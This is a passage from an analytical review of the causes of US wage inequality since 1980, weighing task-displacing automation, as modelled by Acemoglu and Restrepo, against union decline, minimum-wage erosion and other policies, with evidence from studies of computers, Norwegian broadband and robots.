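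The TFP figure depends directly on an assumed cost saving. The average worker's group lost about 17% of its tasks, labour received about two-thirds of income, and the model assumes that each automated task became 30% cheaper. Multiplying the three gives 0.17 × 0.67 × 0.30, or about 3.4%. The 30% figure is for industrial robots, but the economists also apply it to software and all other equipment because they have no comparable data for those. If the true saving were 60%, TFP would rise by nearly 7%, average pay would be about 5% higher than in their estimate, and the loss for men without a high-school diploma would shrink by more than half. Relative pay would hardly change, so the estimate of how much automation widened pay gaps is more reliable than the estimate of how far it lowered anyone's real wage.

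### Could something else explain the pattern?

The measure depends on falling labour shares, which can have many causes. If a firm gains market power and raises its prices, it pays out a smaller share of its income in wages without automating anything, but the first version of the measure would count this as automation.

The technology data are a check on this. Robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery together explain 45% of the differences between industries in how far labour's share fell. Acemoglu and Restrepo then added six other possible causes, one at a time: imported parts, capital per unit of output, the concentration of sales in a few firms, price markups, Chinese competition and the decline of unions. None had a clear effect, and technology still explained between 40% and 46%. With only 49 industries, this test could easily miss a moderate effect. More than half of the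 variation remains unexplained, but the second version of the measure leaves that part out and gives similar results. In the regressions with schooling, it accounts for 63% of the changes in pay, compared with 72% for the first version.

Routine work might also be standing in for something else. Perhaps people in routine jobs were losing ground everywhere, for reasons that had nothing to do with machines. If so, their pay should have fallen even in industries where labour's share held up, and it did not. When the regression includes specialisation in routine jobs as a separate factor, that factor has no detectable effect, while task displacement keeps its full effect. Routine workers fell behind only where labour's share was falling too. This is probably the most persuasive check in the paper, although it demands a lot of the data. Across different versions of this test, displacement's share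 of the changes runs from 29% to 111%. (A share above 100% means that the other factors in the regression pushed the other way.)

The economists also tested whether low-paid workers in declining industries were hurt whether or not their jobs were routine. They found no sign of this, and if anything low-paid workers in those industries did slightly better than the displacement measure alone would predict. The results also don't depend much on how routine jobs are defined. When the economists replaced their definition with Michael Webb's ratings of how well robots or software could do each occupation, displacement accounted for 45% to 56% of the changes, after controls for education, sex and manufacturing.

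None of these checks can rule out that some other shock hit routine workers hardest in the industries that automated most. The decline of unions in manufacturing is an obvious candidate.

Another weakness is that the industry data begin in 1987, but the steep fall in pay at the bottom was over by 1985. The economists cover the earlier years by extending the pace of change in those data back to 1980. The resulting measure can show which groups lost most over the whole period, but not that automation caused the early fall.

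### Automation before and after 1987

Machines took over many tasks in the 1950s and 1960s, when wage inequality hardly changed. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the difference between that period and recent decades to the supply of new work. They found that in the three decades before the article, machines displaced workers faster, especially in manufacturing, while the creation of new tasks slowed and productivity grew more slowly.

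*Unpacking Skill Bias*, a follow-up by the same economists, quantifies the two forces. Robohub reports the figures in *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*. The annual rates here are simple averages.

| Period | Displacement | New tasks | Displacement per year | New tasks per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1947–1987 | 17% | 19% | 0.43% | 0.48% |
| 1987–2016 | 16% | 10% | 0.55% | 0.34% |

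New tasks slightly more than offset automation in the first period but fell well short of it after 1987. The slowdown in new tasks, from 0.48% to 0.34% a year, contributed about as much to this change as faster automation did. If new tasks had continued at the earlier pace, they would have offset most of the automation after 1987.

The economists inferred displacement and the creation of new tasks from changes in industries' labour shares, after allowing for changes in wages and the cost of capital. They did not count jobs, although Robohub describes displacement as job loss. They counted a fall in labour share as displacement and a rise as new tasks. If both happened in an industry at once, only the difference would show, so the true totals are probably higher.

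Acemoglu told Robohub that many of the jobs technology created from the 1960s to the 1980s went to low-skill workers, while the new tasks of the 1990s and 2000s mostly benefited high-skill workers. Less-educated workers therefore got fewer new tasks to replace the ones they lost.

### Automating the well-paid jobs

The 2022 model assumes that competition sets wages, so a displaced worker moves to another job at the going rate for people like them. Many displaced workers did worse than that. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2024, revised October 2025) adds worker rents to the model. Rents are pay above what workers could earn elsewhere, and they can come from bargaining, licensing rules or employers paying extra to keep staff motivated.

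Firms gain the most from automating jobs that pay rents, meaning wages above what the workers could earn elsewhere. Suppose a machine operator earns $27 an hour but could earn $20 elsewhere, and a machine can do the same work for $24. Automating the job saves the firm $3 an hour. But the economy loses $4 an hour, because it uses up $24 of output to provide the machine and the operator moves to a job that produces only $20.

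If this happened on a large scale, pay should have fallen unevenly within each group. The worst-paid members earn no rents, so they lose only what the whole group loses through lower demand for its work. Better-paid members have rents to lose as well, though the very best paid may keep theirs if machines can't do their jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo found this pattern. For each extra 10 points of task displacement, pay fell by about 16% between the 5th and 40th percentiles of a group and by 25% to 30% between the 70th and 90th. At the 99th percentile, it fell by about as much as at the bottom.

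They also looked directly at whether automation had moved people out of jobs that paid rents. They identified these jobs by comparing what the same kind of worker earned in different industries and occupations, how much pay people lost after a layoff, and how rarely people quit. Quit rates are useful evidence because people should not be especially reluctant to leave a job whose high pay only makes up for danger or boredom. The estimates imply that automated jobs had paid 19% to 45% more than the workers could earn elsewhere, with a central figure of 35%.

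When the model includes rents, automation accounts for 52% of the rise in inequality between groups since 1980. Lower demand for the displaced workers' labour accounts for 42 percentage points of this, and lost rents for the other 10. The 42 is lower than the 50% in the 2022 paper because the earlier model left out rents, so some of the effect of losing them showed up as displacement.

The effect on actual pay is larger. Real pay for men without degrees fell by 6.5% over the period. Automation would have lowered it by 2.4% without lost rents and by 8% with them. Women without degrees would have gained 2.4% without lost rents, but instead lost 2.2%. Average pay across all workers rises by 4.5% without lost rents and by 0.5% with them.

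Most of the productivity gain is also lost. Cheaper production alone would have raised TFP by 3%, but moving people into jobs where they produce less cancels 90% of that at the central estimate of rents, and 60% if automated jobs had paid only 20% more than the alternatives. The net TFP gain is between 0.3% and 1.3%, during a period when American TFP rose by 30%. If automated jobs had paid 50% more, automation would have lowered both TFP and average pay. Total output in the model still grows by 14.4%, but nearly all of the increase goes into building machines, and consumption rises by less than half a percent.

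The 60–90% range allows for uncertainty about rents but not about the saving from automation, which is fixed at 30%. The loss from misplacing workers is 2.7% of TFP at the central estimate and does not depend much on that saving. If machines had cut costs by 60%, the gross gain would have been about 6%, and less than half of it would have been lost. The model also assumes that the pay premium in each job is fixed. If competition or weaker unions would have removed those premiums anyway, some of the damage the model attributes to machines would have happened without them.

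Automation narrowed pay gaps within the groups that lost the most tasks, because it removed their better-paid jobs. Consistent with this, pay gaps among workers without degrees stayed flat and then shrank from the 1990s, while those among graduates kept widening. Automation therefore probably accounts for a smaller share of the overall rise in US wage inequality than the 52% it accounts for between groups.

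### Can a falling labour share raise pay?

In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) seem to conclude the opposite. They estimate that the falling labour share contributed about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, and that a further fall would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied.

They begin with an identity:

average hourly pay = labour share × output per hour

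If workers produce $100 an hour and receive 65% of it, they earn $65. If machines then take over more tasks, cutting labour's share to 62% but raising output to $110 an hour, workers earn $68.20. Pay rises whenever output grows enough to more than offset the smaller share. For a given amount of capital per hour worked, some labour share gives the highest wage, and Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy this share depends only on that amount of capital. A country with a lot of machinery and a high labour share is, in effect, using people for work that its capital could do.

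They then fitted a standard production function to the data. For the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall in labour's share raises average pay by 2.4%. The 16% comes from applying this estimate to the actual fall in the share of about 0.1% a year, which adds about 0.24% a year to pay. In the other eleven countries, labour's share rose slightly after 1995, and the same method implies that this slowed pay growth.

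Much of the conflict with Acemoglu and Restrepo is only apparent. Autor and Kausik estimate the effect on average pay, which can rise even when some groups suffer large losses. Automation also raises average pay in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, by 4.5% before accounting for lost rents. Autor and Kausik acknowledge that a falling labour share can increase inequality and lower wages in some sectors. The period they study also includes the 1950s and 1960s, when pay was growing quickly for almost everyone.

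The 16% figure itself is fragile. When capital and labour substitute for each other about as easily as the American estimates suggest, the percentage effect on pay of a 1% fall in the labour share is roughly

s × ln k − 1

where s is the labour share and ln k is the natural logarithm of capital per hour worked. With s at 0.62 and, for illustration, $200 of capital per hour, this gives 0.62 × 5.3 − 1 = 2.3, close to the published estimate. But the logarithm depends on the unit. If the same capital is counted in thousands of dollars, k is 0.2, its logarithm is −1.6, and the formula gives −2.0, so the same fall in labour's share would lower pay. Nothing in the economy has changed. The positive result depends on treating a dollar of capital and an hour of work as equivalent units, and the fit to past data does little to test that, because a different constant in the equation can absorb most of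 the change of unit. Autor and Kausik converted yen, kronor and pounds into euros to make the countries comparable, but this only applies the same choice of unit to all of them.

Even so, a falling labour share does not by itself prove that workers are worse off. Whether average pay rises depends on how much extra output the machines produce and why the share fell. Autor and Kausik assume that the share fell because of new technology or more capital in competitive markets. They would expect wages to fall along with the share if the cause were instead firms gaining market power or capturing rents.

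## Did weaker unions and other policies matter more than technology?

Some economists think employers gained more power over pay after 1980, and that technology had little to do with it. They include Lawrence Mishel, Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer, who have made this case at the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), and Dean Baker. They accept that firms kept automating, but argue that firms had been doing so for two centuries and that the change after 1980 was in policy. EPI (2026) maintains that opinion on this question had been moving toward its view until AI arrived.

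### The case for bargaining power

In a competitive labour market, an employer who pays less than the going rate loses its staff. A fall in a group's pay must therefore come from a change in the supply of those workers or the demand for them, and technology is an obvious candidate. Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, argue that economists who start from this model have largely settled the question in advance. If people can't easily leave a job, the employer can choose from a range of wages, and where pay ends up in that range depends on unions, the legal minimum and how many other firms are hiring.

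There is good evidence that employers have the power to hold pay below the competitive level. Mishel and Bivens (2021), in *Identifying the policy levers generating wage suppression and wage inequality*, cite research in which employers could hold it 20% to 50% below. There is less evidence that this power grew. Two of the studies they cite found an increase since the late 1990s, and a third found no change between 2003 and 2012. Mishel and Bivens therefore argue that employers always had this power, and that the forces restraining them weakened.

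Unions are the clearest example. Baker (2026) reports in *On the Money* that about a third of American private-sector workers belonged to a union in the 1950s and 1960s, compared with about 6% now. Baker blames the law, which imposes trivial penalties on companies that fire the leader of an organising drive and lets companies stall for years over a first contract. The federal minimum wage also fell, from 52.8% of the median full-time wage in 1968 to 33.3% in 2017. Unemployment averaged about half a percentage point below the rate consistent with stable inflation in the thirty years before 1979, and 0.8 points above it from 1979 to 2017. Mishel and Bivens also point to trade agreements, which exposed factory workers to low-wage competition while protecting profits and professional pay.

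Truck driving shows how deregulation and weaker unions could lower pay in a job that machines hadn't taken over. Congress began deregulating the industry in the late 1970s, and its unions shrank. Heavy-truck drivers' average annual pay fell 20%, from $55,500 in 1979, adjusted for inflation, to $44,500 in 2017, according to a New York Times editorial that Mishel and Bivens quote. Drivers also worked longer hours. A defender of the task model could answer that displaced factory workers sought driving jobs and pushed wages down. The trucking figures alone can't show which explanation is right.

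Baker, like Bivens and Zipperer, also points to periods when technology advanced quickly and most people did well, such as the post-war decades and the late 1990s, when the internet spread and wages rose at every level because unemployment was very low. These episodes refute the idea that fast technical progress must hurt typical workers, but Acemoglu and Restrepo don't hold that idea. In their model, large cost savings or enough new tasks can make up for displacement.

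### Adding up the policies

Mishel and Bivens tried to explain why typical pay grew more slowly than productivity. Between 1979 and 2017, net productivity grew by 56% and median hourly compensation by 13%, both adjusted for consumer price inflation, a gap of 43 percentage points. They added up estimates of each policy's effect on the median wage, mostly from other people's research.

| Cause | Effect on median pay by 2017 | Share of the gap |
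| --- | --- | --- |
| High unemployment | −10.0% | 23% |
| Weaker unions | −7.9% | 18% |
| Trade with low-wage countries | −5.6% | 13% |
| Large buyers squeezing suppliers | −3.4% | 8% |
| Outsourcing to contractors | −2.25% | 5% |
| Non-compete agreements | −2.25% | 5% |
| Employees misclassified as contractors | −1.0% | 2% |
| Weaker overtime rules | −0.3% | 1% |
| Lower minimum wage | 0.0% | 0% |
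| Automation | 0.0% | 0% |
| Total | −32.7% | 76% |

The minimum wage has no effect in the table, probably because it doesn't affect pay as high as the median. At the 10th percentile, it matters more than any other factor. Mishel and Bivens estimate that its decline lowered pay there by 16.7% and that high unemployment lowered it by another 11.6%. Pay at the 10th percentile fell by 2.1% over the period, so it would have risen substantially without these two causes.

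The estimates vary a lot in quality. The largest depends on which unemployment rate counts as full employment, and Mishel and Bivens use 5.5%. If policymakers could have kept unemployment at 5%, they calculate, median pay would have been 18.3% higher rather than 10% higher. Using that figure in the table would raise the explained share of the gap from 76% to about 95%. The outsourcing estimate multiplies 15% of jobs by a 15% pay cut, and Mishel and Bivens call it speculative. The trade estimate was for workers without a four-year degree, who are not quite the same group as workers around the median.

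Adding the rows also risks counting the same loss several times. If a warehouse worker leaves a union job for a contractor that supplies Walmart, the lost pay could be counted under unions, outsourcing and large buyers. Mishel and Bivens acknowledge some double counting between outsourcing and large buyers, but think that changes in corporate structure they could not measure, such as deregulation, probably offset it.

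Mishel and Bivens assigned automation a zero for 1995 to 2017 because several indirect signs of automation had slowed by then, but they did not estimate its effect. They left 1979 to 1995 blank, saying they had not examined those years but doubted that automation mattered. Their summary table nevertheless shows 0.0% for the whole period. The unexamined years include the early 1980s, when pay at the bottom fell fastest. The table therefore shows that policy could account for most of the gap, but it does not compare policy with technology.

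### Unions and the minimum wage

*Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages* (Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd, 2021) provides the most detailed estimates for unions and minimum wages. It accounts for spillovers, which earlier studies mostly left out. A higher minimum wage also raises pay for people earning slightly above it, and a strong union also raises pay at nearby non-union firms because their owners want to give staff less reason to organise.

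Fortin and her colleagues divided the pay scale at 57 points and estimated how likely a worker with given characteristics was to earn more than each amount. They allowed this probability to vary with the minimum wage and with the share of workers in the same state and industry who belonged to unions. They then used these results to estimate what the pay distribution would have looked like if unions and the minimum wage had not declined.

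They found that unions and the minimum wage account for 53% of the growth in wage dispersion (the standard deviation of log wages) among men between 1979 and 2017, and 28% among women. The decline of unions explains 20% of the growing gap between the 90th percentile and the median among men, or 40% when spillovers are included. The minimum wage matters mostly at lower wages and mostly for women, and it accounts for about two-thirds of the growth in inequality in the bottom half of women's pay.

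Economists have argued about the minimum-wage spillovers for two decades. David Lee found in 1999 that the falling minimum explained almost all of the growth in the gap between median and 10th-percentile wages in the 1980s. Lee measured both low pay and the minimum wage relative to the median in each state. Autor, Alan Manning and Christopher Smith objected in 2016 that survey samples measure those medians imprecisely. If a sample overstates a state's median, low pay and the minimum wage both look too low, so the two seem related even if they are not. Their correction gave much smaller spillovers. Fortin and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating everything in one step. They still find spillovers about as large as Lee's for the 1980s, but smaller ones afterwards. One possible reason is that the real federal minimum fell by more than 30% in the 1980s, while later changes were smaller and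 often temporary.

The union result is harder to trust as a measure of cause and effect because unions aren't spread across states at random. If robots closed union plants in Michigan and also lowered pay nearby, this method could count the whole loss as an effect of union decline. Fortin and colleagues partly address this problem by controlling for separate trends in each industry and each state. They also tried to use the right-to-work laws that Indiana, Michigan and Wisconsin passed between 2011 and 2015, which weakened unions for political reasons, but the samples were too small to support a firm conclusion.

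Henry Farber and co-authors used an earlier and better natural experiment. Fortin and colleagues report that Farber's team studied the effects of the Wagner Act of 1935, which protected the right to organise, and the wartime National War Labor Board. Both raised union membership more in some states than in others, and Farber's team concluded that higher membership reduced wage inequality. This is good evidence that unions reduce wage inequality, but it doesn't show how much of the later increase came from their decline.

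These figures overlap with those of Mishel and Bivens, who took their union estimate from an unpublished run of the Fortin model and used the same work for their minimum wage estimate. The two papers therefore count as one fairly strong piece of evidence on unions.

### The evidence against automation

Mishel also argues that automation does not fit the record, most fully in EPI's *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression*. The main evidence is a comparison of growth in two pay gaps, measured in log points a year. A log point is a change of about 1%.

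| Period | College premium | Gap between 95th percentile and median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1979–2000 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 2000–2019 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

Between 2000 and 2019, the wage gap at the top widened by about 19 log points, while the college premium rose by only 2.5 log points. Graduates' real wages did not grow between 2000 and 2014. If computers were making graduates increasingly valuable, their pay should have kept rising faster than other workers' pay, especially since the supply of graduates was growing slowly.

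This comes close to ruling out the idea that skill-biased technology explains inequality after 2000. It is weaker evidence against the task model, where machines can take over anyone's work. In line with that model, Baksy (2024), in *Technology Adoption and the Slowdown in Skilled Labor Demand*, argues that as graduates became expensive in the 1980s and 1990s, firms had more reason to buy software that did some of their work, such as preparing tax returns or searching legal documents. In Baksy's model, the college premium would have been 8 percentage points higher in 2019 without this switch. Baksy also found that accountants' wages grew more slowly in areas where more firms had adopted accounting software. But the model has only two kinds of worker, skilled and unskilled, so it cannot explain why pay for the best-paid 5% kept rising faster than everyone else's.

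EPI also cites a decline in the usual signs of automation. Investment in software grew by about 16% a year from 1995 to 2002 but by about 4% a year from 2007 to 2016. Growth in the total capital stock slowed from 5.1% to 1.7%. Bivens and Mishel found that the share of total employment shifting from shrinking occupations to growing ones each decade fell from 12–13% between 1940 and 1980 to about 6% after 2000. Mishel thinks automation widens pay gaps only when it accelerates, because steady automation did not widen them in the 1950s.

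These figures make a surge of automation after 2000 unlikely. But demand for labour can weaken without faster automation if fewer new tasks are created, and Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the slowdown in new tasks mattered about as much as faster automation did. Investment totals are also a crude measure of displacement, because a cheap program can replace many clerks and an expensive data centre may replace none.

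### Inequality within groups and at the very top

About 60% of the rise in wage inequality lies within education groups, according to EPI, and so cannot come from a growing gap between graduates and everyone else. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute about half of the change in pay *between* demographic groups to automation, but differences between groups are only part of the total rise. If they made up 40% of it, automation would account for about a fifth of the total. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because Acemoglu and Restrepo's groups are narrower than education groups, but it still leaves room for institutions to explain a great deal. Automation's half and Fortin and colleagues' 53% for men are shares of different totals, so they cannot be compared directly.

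Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that automation also changed pay within groups, because workers lost rents (pay above what they could earn elsewhere). But those losses narrowed pay gaps among people without degrees, and the gaps within groups widened mostly among graduates.

Neither side convincingly explains why pay rose so much for the highest earners. Between 1979 and 2019, annual wages, including share options that executives cashed in, grew by 160% for the top 1% and by 345% for the top 0.1%, compared with 26% for the bottom 90%. Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparison of groups leaves out most of the growth at the top. Mishel and Bivens say that the pay typical workers lost went to the top, and they attribute much of the growth there to executives and financiers using their position to take a larger share. But their table estimates only what held the median down, not why so much of the money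 went to a few thousand executives instead of, say, to shareholders or to customers through lower prices.

### Did the middle really hollow out?

The decline of middle-paid occupations is the best-known evidence that computers changed the labour market, but EPI disputes it. EPI says that employment has not polarized since 1999 and cites *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, a 2019 paper by Jennifer Hunt and Ryan Nunn, as confirmation. Hunt and Nunn found almost the reverse. In their data, the share of employment in low-paid occupations grew only between 2002 and 2012. The growth that other economists had found in the 1990s came from a change in how the Census Bureau classified occupations in 2000, which made low-paid occupations look larger.

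Their dates don't support the computer explanation any better, since computers and wage inequality had both been growing for two decades by 2002. Hunt and Nunn also doubt that studying occupations can reveal much about pay. They calculate that 86% of the rise in wage inequality between 1973 and 2018 took place within detailed occupations. Only three of 330 occupations had average pay at or below the 10th percentile in 1983, so "low-paid occupations" employ many people who are not low-paid. When they sorted workers by individual real wages, the share with middling pay fell, the share at the top grew strongly, and the share at the bottom shrank slightly.

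This removes one popular argument for automation as the cause of wider pay gaps, but it adds little evidence against that explanation. Hunt and Nunn accept that computers may be widening pay gaps in ways that occupational data cannot show. For example, the census still counts a secretary as a secretary after software takes over half her tasks. Hunt and Nunn also do find growing polarization between occupations when they look separately at workers without degrees.

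### The timing of the early 1980s

David Card and John DiNardo described another problem with the technology explanation in *Skill-Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality* (2002). Overall wage inequality rose steeply in the early 1980s and then stabilised in the 1990s, though computers kept getting better and cheaper. IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, so the largest rise in inequality came before most offices had one. They added that the theory did not easily explain changes in other pay gaps, such as women's gains on men in the 1980s.

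The puzzle is most serious for the bottom half of the pay scale. The gap between the top and the middle kept widening for decades, as we would expect if the cause were slow-moving, like technology. Factories had computer-controlled machine tools and robots before offices had PCs, so automation could have caused the early losses, but Acemoglu and Restrepo's industry data begin in 1987 and cannot show that it did.

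The evidence that the minimum wage and unemployment drove the fall in low pay in the early 1980s is stronger than the evidence for automation. Congress left the federal minimum wage at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990 while prices rose, and unemployment reached 10.8% at the end of 1982. This explanation works less well for men without degrees, because the minimum wage had its largest effects on women.

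### Countries with similar technology

Rich countries can all buy the same computers and robots, so comparing them should help show the effect of institutions. Canada is the closest comparison for the United States. Its median pay kept up with productivity better than America's did, and inequality among its workers grew less. Baker notes that Canadian union membership also did not collapse as American membership did. He attributes this partly to rules that let an arbitrator impose a first contract when an employer stalls. If new technology had made unions obsolete, it should have done so in Canada too.

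In Western Europe, the share of jobs in middle-paid occupations fell in every country that Goos, Manning and Salomons studied, including those with strong unions. Together with the Canadian evidence, this suggests that technology changed the mix of jobs nearly everywhere, while institutions strongly influenced pay.

Protecting pay could reduce employment. In the task model, firms that can't cut the wages of displaced workers cut jobs instead, and Pierre Cahuc argues that this happened in France. Bivens and Zipperer present evidence to the contrary. They compared employment rates across countries for people aged 25 to 64 who had finished high school but had no degree. After 2000, the rate fell sharply in the United States but not in the other countries they charted, and it rose in Germany and Great Britain.

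That counts against the view that American wage flexibility saved jobs, but it compares only a few countries on one measure. Pension rules, women's employment and the share of people who go to university also changed differently in each country over the same years. The chart doesn't measure how much technology each country adopted, and economists can't assume that adoption was the same, because higher wages give firms more reason to automate.

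### Other explanations for the falling labour share

Acemoglu and Restrepo infer displacement partly from falling labour shares, so it matters whether something else could have lowered them.

One possible cause of the fall in the labour share is the growth of dominant firms. Autor and co-authors estimated in 2017 that rising concentration of sales could account for a third of the fall between 1997 and 2012. Large firms usually pay out less of their revenue in wages, so the national labour share falls as they grow, even if each firm's own share stays the same. Simcha Barkai (2020) argues more directly that market power is the cause. Barkai divides non-wage income into the normal return on equipment and buildings, and pure profit above that. If machines had replaced workers, the return on capital should have taken a larger share of income. Barkai found that the shares of labour and capital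 both fell, while pure profit grew.

Mishel and Bivens point out that economists can't measure this split well, because firms don't report a normal return separately from their profits. With better measurement, that finding would be strong evidence against automation as the main cause. Mishel and Bivens also doubt that monopoly pricing is the answer, because it should have raised inflation, which was low. Labour's share of corporate income also rose from 75.6% to 77.3% between 2016 and 2019, as unemployment fell from 4.9% to 3.7%. Lower unemployment improves workers' bargaining position but doesn't weaken monopolies. A three-year recovery is thin evidence about a forty-year trend, but it suggests that part of the fall was reversible.

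The rise of dominant firms is hard to separate from technology as an explanation. In Baksy's model, the most productive firms invest most in new technology, need fewer workers for each dollar of sales and then take business from their competitors. Automation in this model therefore makes the economy more concentrated and lowers the labour share. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no clear effect from concentration or price markups when they compared industries, but that was a weak test.

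Another part of the fall may come from how income is recorded. The owner of a dental practice or consulting firm can often take income as profit instead of salary, and since the 1986 tax reform many American owners have had tax reasons to do so. These owners do the same work, but the national accounts record less of their income as pay. Many of these businesses are legally corporations, so the problem also affects the corporate figures, which seem to avoid the difficulty of classifying self-employed income.

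The part of the fall that came from counting software and other intellectual property as investment is also partly a matter of definition. But a company that spends money on software to replace its payroll clerks has moved income from labour to capital, and the revised accounts capture that better than the old ones did.

If much of the decline came from profits or accounting, Acemoglu and Restrepo's broad measure of displacement is too large. Their narrower measure, which is based on technology data, is less open to this criticism.

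### Can anyone separate technology from bargaining power?

When a worker loses a good union job to a machine, economists using the usual methods have trouble dividing the lost pay between automation and weak unions. Suppose a company installs a machine, and an operator who earned $27 an hour has to take a $20 job elsewhere. Without the machine, the operator would still earn $27, so automation explains the whole $7 loss. But if a stronger union could have made the company retrain the operator at the same pay, the weak union also explains the whole $7. Two studies could each correctly attribute 100% of the loss to a different cause, so the shares that economists assign to automation, unions and trade need not add up to 100%.

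Unions and automation also affect each other. High union pay gives companies a reason to automate, and automation then reduces union membership. Mishel and two co-authors estimate that automation and globalisation together explain less than a fifth of the decline in private-sector collective bargaining. If that is right, they account for at most about 1.6 points of the 7.9% that Mishel and Bivens attribute to weaker unions.

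New technology can also weaken workers without replacing any of them. Bivens and Zipperer describe the electronic recorders in long-haul trucks, which companies first installed to check that drivers were resting enough. Employers now value the recorders because the data lets them pay drivers only for the hours when the cargo is moving. Bivens and Zipperer think the powerful truckers' union of the 1950s would have refused the recorders, or that drivers could use them to prove how long they wait unpaid at ports. They conclude that the problem is power, not technology, but it would be just as accurate to say that drivers lost out because of both the weak union and the recorders.

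Acemoglu and Restrepo's measure would miss most of this, because the driver still does the driving. It would also miss a pay cut that an employer wins by threatening to buy a machine but never buying it.

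## What do direct studies of computers and robots show?

Economists can also study one technology at a time by comparing the people, places or firms that got it with those that did not. This is more direct than inferring automation from falling labour shares, as Acemoglu and Restrepo did for the whole economy. The results look contradictory at first. Robots reduced employment in American towns but did not reduce overall employment in Germany, and the French firms that bought them added jobs.

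### Computers and pencils

Krueger (1993), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, asked whether Americans who used a computer at work earned more than similar people who did not. He used household surveys from 1984, when 25% of workers used a computer, and 1989, when 37% did. In the 1991 working-paper version, users earned 38% more per hour than non-users in 1989. The gap fell to 21% after adjusting for education, experience, sex, union membership and similar characteristics, and to 11% after also adjusting for detailed occupation and industry. Krueger put the premium at 10–15% and tentatively attributed it to the computer itself. Graduates were much more likely to use one, so if he was right, the spread of computers accounted for a third to a half of the rise in the return to education in the 1980s.

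*The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (DiNardo and Pischke, 1996) repeated the analysis with three West German surveys from 1979 to 1992, each of nearly 30,000 workers. The surveys also covered other tools, and the same method gave these results.

| At work, the person uses | Difference in hourly pay |
| --- | --- |
| A computer | +11% to +17% |
| A telephone | +12% to +14% |
| A pen or pencil | +11% to +13% |
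| A calculator | +9% to +13% |
| A chair (mostly sits) | about +10% |
| Hand tools, such as a hammer | about −10% |

German workers who use pencils earn about a tenth more than those who don't, because they tend to have office jobs, which pay more for reasons unrelated to pencils. The same could be true of people who use computers.

Suppose a company has 50 office staff who earn $20 an hour and 50 workshop staff who earn $15. It gives computers to 40 people in the office and 10 in the workshop, and nobody's pay changes. Computer users now earn $19 on average and everyone else earns $16, so a survey would show a 19% premium for computer use even though the computers didn't raise anyone's pay. Comparing office staff only with each other would remove the gap. But if managers gave the first computers to their best clerks, a gap would remain even among clerks, and surveys rarely record who the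 best clerks are.

Following the same people over time helps with this problem, because a worker's ability changes little from one year to the next. DiNardo and Pischke cite a French study in which the computer premium was 7% in a comparison of different workers but less than 1% when the study followed individuals. In a British study, about two-thirds of the premium remained. Oosterbeek and Ponce found that workers in urban Ecuador saw their wages rise about 10% when they started using a computer but not at all when they started using desk materials. Even this evidence can mislead, since some people get a computer because they have just been promoted.

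If all of Krueger's premium reflected higher productivity, computers would have added 0.38% a year to American output in the mid-1980s. Standard growth accounting put their contribution at about 0.16%. So some of the premium may reflect higher productivity, but probably less than half.

Comparing the wages of computer users and non-users is also a poor way to look for displacement. If payroll software replaces a clerk who then takes a badly paid job in a shop, the measured premium for computer users rises because the clerk now counts as a non-user, even though no user earns more.

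### Broadband in Norway

A convincing comparison needs some people to get a technology earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their pay. Norway's broadband programme came close to this. The government wanted to offer access everywhere at the same price, but money was limited and mountains and fjords slowed the work, so the country's 428 municipalities got broadband at different times. Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015), in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, linked the rollout to records of pay and employment from 2001 to 2007. In simplified form, their model is

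log hourly wage = municipality effect + year effect + δ × share of households with access

The municipality effect removes lasting differences between places, such as higher pay in Oslo, and the year effect removes changes common to the whole country. δ (delta) then measures whether pay grew unusually fast where and when access was spreading. The economists estimated a separate δ for each level of education.

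Going from no broadband access to full access raised graduates' hourly pay by about 2% and their employment rate by about 2 percentage points. It lowered the pay of people who had not finished high school by about 1%, and had no clear effect on people who had finished high school but had no degree. By 2007, graduates were earning 1.8% more than they would have without broadband. Everyone else was earning 0.6% less, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

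Employers kept most of the gain, at least in the short run. A ten-percentage-point rise in broadband access raised firms' output by 0.4% for the same inputs, but only about a fifth of the increase in graduates' productivity went into their pay. Akerman and colleagues also found signs that broadband helped people doing non-routine analytical work and replaced some routine work, as the task account predicts.

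Broadband does not seem to have reached first the places where graduates' pay was about to rise anyway. Its timing was unrelated to earlier growth in wages and employment, and the estimates barely changed when the economists allowed each municipality its own trend or left out the biggest cities. These results are therefore much better evidence than the computer premium that office technology can favour educated workers. But the effect is modest. Broadband widened the pay gap between graduates and others by about 2.4%, while in the United States graduates' advantage over high-school leavers grew from 38% to 55% between 1979 and 1989.

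### Robots in American towns

Most research on robots follows the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, which defines an industrial robot as a machine that works without a human operator and can be reprogrammed for several manual tasks, such as welding, painting and packing. The number of these robots in the United States quadrupled between 1993 and 2007, an increase of about one per thousand workers.

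Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work. They had no count of robots in each zone, so they predicted one from the industries there:

exposure = sum over industries of (share of the zone's workers in the industry × growth in robots per thousand workers in that industry)

The growth figures come from European countries that were ahead of the United States in robotics, so an American industry that bought robots because of its own labour disputes, for example, would not distort the measure.

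A zone where 10% of workers make cars has an exposure of 4 if robots in carmaking grew by 40 per thousand workers and the zone's other industries used none. Each unit of exposure lowered the employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, relative to a zone with no exposure. On that basis, this zone's employment rate would have fallen by about 1.6 points and its wages by about 3%. Around three-quarters of the people who lost work left the labour force instead of looking for another job, and more people claimed retirement and disability benefits. Jobs also disappeared in construction, shops and personal services, because their customers had less to spend.

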